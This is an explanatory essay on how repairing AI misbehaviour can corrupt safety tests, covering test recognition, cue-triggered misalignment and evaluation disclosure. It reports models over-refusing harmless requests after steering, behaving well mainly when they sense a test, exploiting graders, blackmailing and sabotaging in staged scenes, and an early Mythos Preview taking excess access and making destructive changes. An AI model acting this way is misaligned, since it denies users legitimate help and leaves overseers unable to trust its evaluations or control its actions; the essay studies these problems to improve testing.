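AdaSteer and AST look equally good in the first column, but a model steered with AST refused more than 70% of the harmless requests. The general knowledge test can miss such refusals, so it can't replace measuring them directly. CAST lowered Gemma's score on that test by only half a point but raised its refusal rate on the harmless requests by 22 percentage points. On a Llama model, CAST lowered the score by less than a tenth of a point and raised the refusal rate by 26 percentage points.

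Even close variants of a known failure were hard to cover completely. Canesse and colleagues ran the four methods on four models, and only one of the sixteen combinations, AST on a Qwen model, removed more than 90% of the failures on these prompts. That model then refused a third of the harmless requests. An automated grader identified refusals and agreed with human judges 92.6% of the time, so small differences between methods mean little.

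The procedure would work just as well for fine-tuning, although the effects of fine-tuning might spread further or do different damage. For the model in the running example, which failed three of 300 items, the procedure would take 87 extra prompts. Like any held-out items, these should come from someone other than the people making the repair, and a developer who trained on them would need new ones.

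Even a good result would apply only to scenarios similar to each failure. The model trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies would probably do very well on paraphrased blackmail scenes, but its weakness appeared only in audits unrelated to those scenes.

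## Whether the tests still measure the same behaviour after repairs

Language models can often detect whether a scenario is staged or real work, so a repair may improve a model's behaviour in staged scenarios without changing what it does elsewhere.

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of staged scenes in which an AI has a chance to do something wrong. These scenes tend to share features that are rare in real work, such as an incriminating email that turns up at a convenient moment. Rewarding good behaviour in them could teach the model to avoid the wrongdoing in general or only in scenes like these, and a test suite made of such scenes would give the same score either way.

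Suppose a model fails in 10% of real situations but never fails when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99% of test items, it fails only 10% of the remaining 1%, so its failure rate on the suite is 0.1% and it has about a 74% chance of passing all 300 items. It would be just as likely to pass a new suite of 300 items written in the same way, because it would recognise them just as often, and if it recognised every item it would pass a suite of any length.

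An effective number of candidates cannot describe this error. Every formula so far assumed that a model which fails a share p of the time in use passes n items with probability (1 − p)^n, and that assumption fails here because the items no longer represent real use. Even if the developer tested a single version on items nobody had seen before, so that every method of counting gave one candidate, the released model could still fail ten times as often as the limit allows. Fresh items correct only for the developer's knowledge of the old ones.

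### Recognising tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives detailed evidence of this problem. A language model acting as an automated auditor played out about 400 scenario ideas with Sonnet 4.5, which refused or objected in about 13% of the transcripts because it suspected a test or a trick. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Sonnet 4.5 brought up being evaluated in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked directly whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than earlier models. Earlier models could probably spot tests too, but mentioned them less readily.

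Anthropic doesn't fully know where this habit came from. It expects the habit is connected to its harmlessness training, which it had widened to cover behaviour broadly similar to some of what it tested. Sonnet 4.5 is also one of the two models Anthropic trained on near-copies of its blackmail tests.

When Anthropic made the tests more realistic by adding a filter that rejected the auditor's least plausible moves, the model showed about 25% fewer signs of recognising the test, and misaligned behaviour rose by about 5%.

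In a more direct experiment, researchers chose 14 patterns in the model's internal signals that seemed to go with recognising a test. One of them, for example, responds to fake or suspicious content, and it had grown stronger on staged scenes during training. The researchers suppressed each pattern in turn and ran the tests again:

| Test | Runs in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, pattern suppressed | Misaligned actions, Sonnet 4 |
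|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 staged temptations | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Most of the patterns had less effect than the maximum shown, and some had none. Suppressing ten random patterns produced no misaligned actions, so interference alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. But Anthropic can't rule out that some of the 14 patterns also carry information about ethics, or that suppressing them weakened the model's reasoning.

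By the usual calculation, 100 prompts without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%. A cautious reader might count only the prompts where the model didn't mention testing. There were fewer than 20 of those, and even 20 without a failure would rule out only rates above 14%. That count may still be too high, because the model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In one scene, the model said nothing about a test and refused to delete incriminating files, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a pattern linked to testing.

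The results also show that recognition explains only part of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. On the staged temptations, the most effective suppression undid roughly three-quarters of the improvement over Sonnet 4, but on research sabotage it undid only a small part. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression and sometimes behaved worse than Sonnet 4. Later training must therefore have improved the model's behaviour in some ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

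Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being evaluated 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Opus 4.1. In at least some cases, Sonnet 4.5 behaved more honestly when its reasoning mentioned a possible test. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low deception rate it measured.

### Newer models

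Later models have continued in the same direction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more spoken recognition of tests than in earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of recognition and of reasoning about being graded, which the model doesn't always put into words. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, both released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also relies on monitoring, outside testing and study of the models' internal signals.

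The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives an idea of how often a model recognises grading without saying so. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model's written reasoning speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. A tool for reading the model's internal signals detected some awareness of grading in about 5% of sampled episodes, and signs of exploiting it in about 0.5%.

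In a June 2026 critique of this card, a critic concludes that reading a model's reasoning reveals only a fraction of what matters. The critic also questions Anthropic's reading of another experiment, in which suppressing recognition in Opus 4.8 moderately increased deception and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic took this as a sign that sensing a test makes the model somewhat more honest and thorough. But suppressing one meaningless pattern, included as a control, reduced talk of testing about as much as suppressing the real ones. The critic argues that the card is less reassuring either way. If Anthropic is right, part of the model's honesty depends on sensing a test. If Anthropic is wrong, the method can't isolate recognition, and nobody knows how much of the honesty depends on it.

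The critic adds that Claude Opus 4.7, which is closely related to Opus 4.8, did much of the screening and grading, so agreement between the two models may reflect shared errors. The critic says that some of the card's conclusions are stated more confidently than its methods justify, but does not call Opus 4.8 unsafe.

### Misbehaviour that returns in a familiar setting

In the cases so far, something about the test triggers good behaviour. Something about real use could also trigger bad behaviour, and a test suite that lacks this trigger will miss the behaviour.

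Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied models that researchers had deliberately made worse. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code without warning the user can make it generally misaligned, giving dangerous advice or endorsing extreme views on subjects unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues applied common remedies and then asked eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, 100 times each. They asked the questions plainly and again with cues from the training data, usually an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

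| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to plain questions | Misaligned answers with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same mixture | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | about 0.1% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code that the user requests for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0% | 7.1% |

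The third row is the closest to an ordinary repair, because the developer finds a misaligned model and trains it on good examples. This worked well, as the average misalignment rate was below the 1% limit used here even with the cue. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions.

Mixing in harmless data was much less effective than results on the plain questions suggested. If prompts with the coding cue make up 5% of real use, the first model fails at least 1.1% of the time overall, which is over the limit. A random sample of 300 real situations would probably catch this, because the model would have less than a 4% chance of passing them all. But if only one prompt in a thousand contains the cue, the same model is well within the limit and can easily pass the sample, even though users who provide the cue will still get a misaligned answer more than a fifth of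 the time.

Developers can't count on guessing the cues that trigger a bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem acceptable, in the hope that the model won't carry it over to other situations. They took examples that had taught a model to answer as Hitler when it saw an unusual formatting instruction, and trained models on them with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Given only the formatting instruction, most of these models almost never claimed to be Hitler, whereas models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the role-play instruction, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with instructions that shared only a few words with the role-play instruction, and even with the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected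 characters.

Anthropic uses inoculation prompting to train its own models, but under conditions that seem to make it safer. The models learn from their own responses, and the training includes their written reasoning. In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 learned from its own responses instead of another model's. Including written reasoning also helped with another model, but neither change eliminated the misalignment.

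All these experiments used small-scale fine-tuning on examples the researchers knew were bad, and none used reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic experiment with more realistic training. In that experiment, safety training on chat removed misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. This resembles the gap that Kutasov and colleagues later blamed for the blackmail.

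### What a dependence on setting says about a model's aims

These experiments don't establish the much stronger claim that a model has aims of its own and behaves well in tests so that its developer will release it. The models trained on insecure code change their behaviour in response to something as trivial as a request for a Python string, which has no obvious connection with avoiding detection. A simpler explanation is that training shifted their behaviour a little in general and much more in settings like the training data.

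Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may just remind Sonnet 4.5 of its ethical principles. When researchers suppressed this recognition during the automated audits, the model misbehaved more, but only by going along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios. It showed no sign of pursuing hidden goals. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes the company as saying that the effect on behaviour is "problematic" even if the cause is harmless.

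Anthropic also found no significant disagreement between the model's behaviour in most tests and in pilot use. This is good evidence against a large and frequent difference. It is weaker evidence about high-stakes situations, which developers stage because they seldom come up in ordinary work.

A pass means the same thing whether or not the model is hiding something, but the remedy depends on which is true. More realistic scenes should help if the model is responding to obvious signs of staging, but a model that was trying to pass its tests would have a reason to look for any signs that remained.

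### The dispute over Anthropic's practice

A critic of Anthropic's 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models argued that the way Anthropic trained and tested the models weakened the card's conclusions. The company had run the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide further training. The critic inferred an unstated rule of training until a snapshot passed enough of the tests and then releasing it. Such a rule guarantees that the released model passes, whether it is aligned, deceptive or well behaved only in cases like the tested ones. The critic also pointed out that Apollo had advised against releasing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and never tested the final one.

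Two of the assessment's co-authors replied. One said that the critic's description was accurate for mundane behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, but not for the whole assessment, most of which had been a search for inputs that made the model misbehave, with no fixed set of tests to pass. The team had also reported some failures without trying hard to repair them. For blackmail, it had tried only measures that it hoped would improve the model's behaviour in general. The team didn't understand the cause, and the only specific repair available was to train on scenes just like the tests, which it considered too narrow.

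The same co-author conceded that an open-ended search has the same problem, because developers can keep making changes until their best search finds nothing. But the co-author thought the team had not optimised very hard against the assessment for this release.

The other co-author said the team's actual rule was to continue until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. If the team had used a lot of information from one test in training, it gave more weight to other tests. It had not reserved any test for the end. This co-author also thought a deceptive model would very likely have slipped up somewhere in the series of snapshots and earlier models the team had examined.

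The two sides disagree more about what the facts imply than about the facts themselves. A stopping rule needs only a small correction if developers learn only which versions failed. The developers here learned far more and used their judgement to decide when to stop, so nobody could list the possible outcomes in advance. The critic is right that a pass under these conditions is hard to interpret. But where the team reported a failure and did not repair it, no repair had distorted the result, so a published rate of blackmail in an unrepaired model is better evidence about that model than a rate of zero after a repair is about the repaired model.

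Anthropic's practice also changed after this exchange. For Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, it used near-copies, the kind of repair that the first co-author had described as too narrow for Claude 4.

The critic asked for tests that developers run only on the final version. The critic recognised that such a test is no longer held out once a release fails it and the developers repair the failures, and suggested using these tests much less often, ideally only once.

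### Anthropic's account of contamination

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* about Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) uses the word "Goodharting" for overfitting to an evaluation. This can happen when developers train on the evaluation, or when they repeatedly adjust the model against it and have many possible adjustments to choose from.

The company reports that it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment evaluations for training, and that it excluded public test sets by searching for marker text. It did not train directly against its audits or its monitoring. When these reveal a problem, though, developers do act on it, and for subtle problems they look for the cause first, as Kutasov and colleagues described. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the usual division of data in machine learning:

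- Audits and monitoring are the test set, which developers don't use while they work on a repair.
- When one of them reveals a problem, developers write a small, fixed evaluation that reproduces it, and compare repairs on that.
- The training data for the repair comes from a third source, unlike either of the others.

This is better than training on near-copies and measuring the result on the originals. But the audits are not strictly held out, because they reveal the problem that the small evaluation reproduces, so their results influence the repair. Even if the next audit creates new conversations, the auditor may still look for the same kinds of failure in the same kinds of scene.

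During an internal pilot, early versions of Mythos Preview took more access than they should have and made destructive changes to get around obstacles. To repair this, Anthropic added training exercises that penalised the behaviour. It did not compare the exercises on any evaluation or imitate the settings where the problems had occurred, so any later improvement in those settings had to come from generalisation. That is encouraging about the repair. The tests are less reassuring, because the most worrying behaviour in the early pilot appeared in real use and not in the evaluations.

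Anthropic also discloses that in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error allowed the code that assigns rewards to see the model's written reasoning. The company doesn't know how much this affected the way the model reasons, but it still judged the risk of Goodharting to be low. In its later system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic refers to a newer risk report from August 2026 and to increased uncertainty about risk after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations.

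### What an outsider would need to know

The four ways of counting need different facts about a model's history. An outsider would also need to know how often the model recognised the tests. The table compares these needs with what Anthropic has published about its own models:

| Information | What it would show | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested, including discarded ones | The lowest plausible number of candidates | Mentions of multiple snapshots |
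| Failures that the developers read | How much they learned from the suite | Kinds of failure, with examples |
| Test items and near-copies used in training | Which results to disregard | A statement that Mythos Preview had none, and an account of those used for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 |
| Tests that influenced no repair, and how often they ran | Which results need no correction | A description of the arrangement for Mythos Preview |
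| How often the model recognised a test | Whether a pass is likely to apply to real use | Rates of spoken recognition and some internal measurements |

The first two rows lack the totals needed for a calculation. Keeping these totals is practical, at least when software does the repairs, since Chen and colleagues recorded every attempt their automated researchers made.

A useful disclosure could be short. Suppose a developer reported that the repair team had tested eleven versions and read forty failures, and that the last version then passed 600 new items that the team had never seen or run on any other version. A reader could conclude that its failure rate in situations like those items is at most 0.5%, whatever happened in the earlier rounds. If two previous versions had failed the same 600-item test and the team had learned only that they failed, the limit would be about 0.7%. If the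 developer also reported that the model had called 80% of the items a test, the reader would have reason to be much more careful about applying either figure to real use.

Other companies may publish less. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Anthropic provided more information about contamination, meaning accidental training on test data, than OpenAI and Google did in the system cards it reviewed. Contamination is only one part of a repair history. Anthropic has removed parts of the public risk report, including some of its section on contamination, to protect intellectual property. It says some external reviewers will see the full text.

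Readers may have to assemble the history from several documents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi notes that the November 2026 system card presents the case for alignment as a list of changes to earlier claims, and worries that an argument presented this way could stay in use after many small changes have undermined it. The testing organisation METR examined an early version of the model the card describes, and that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Unless the card describes what changed between the two versions, readers can't tell how far an outside result applies to the model they are using.
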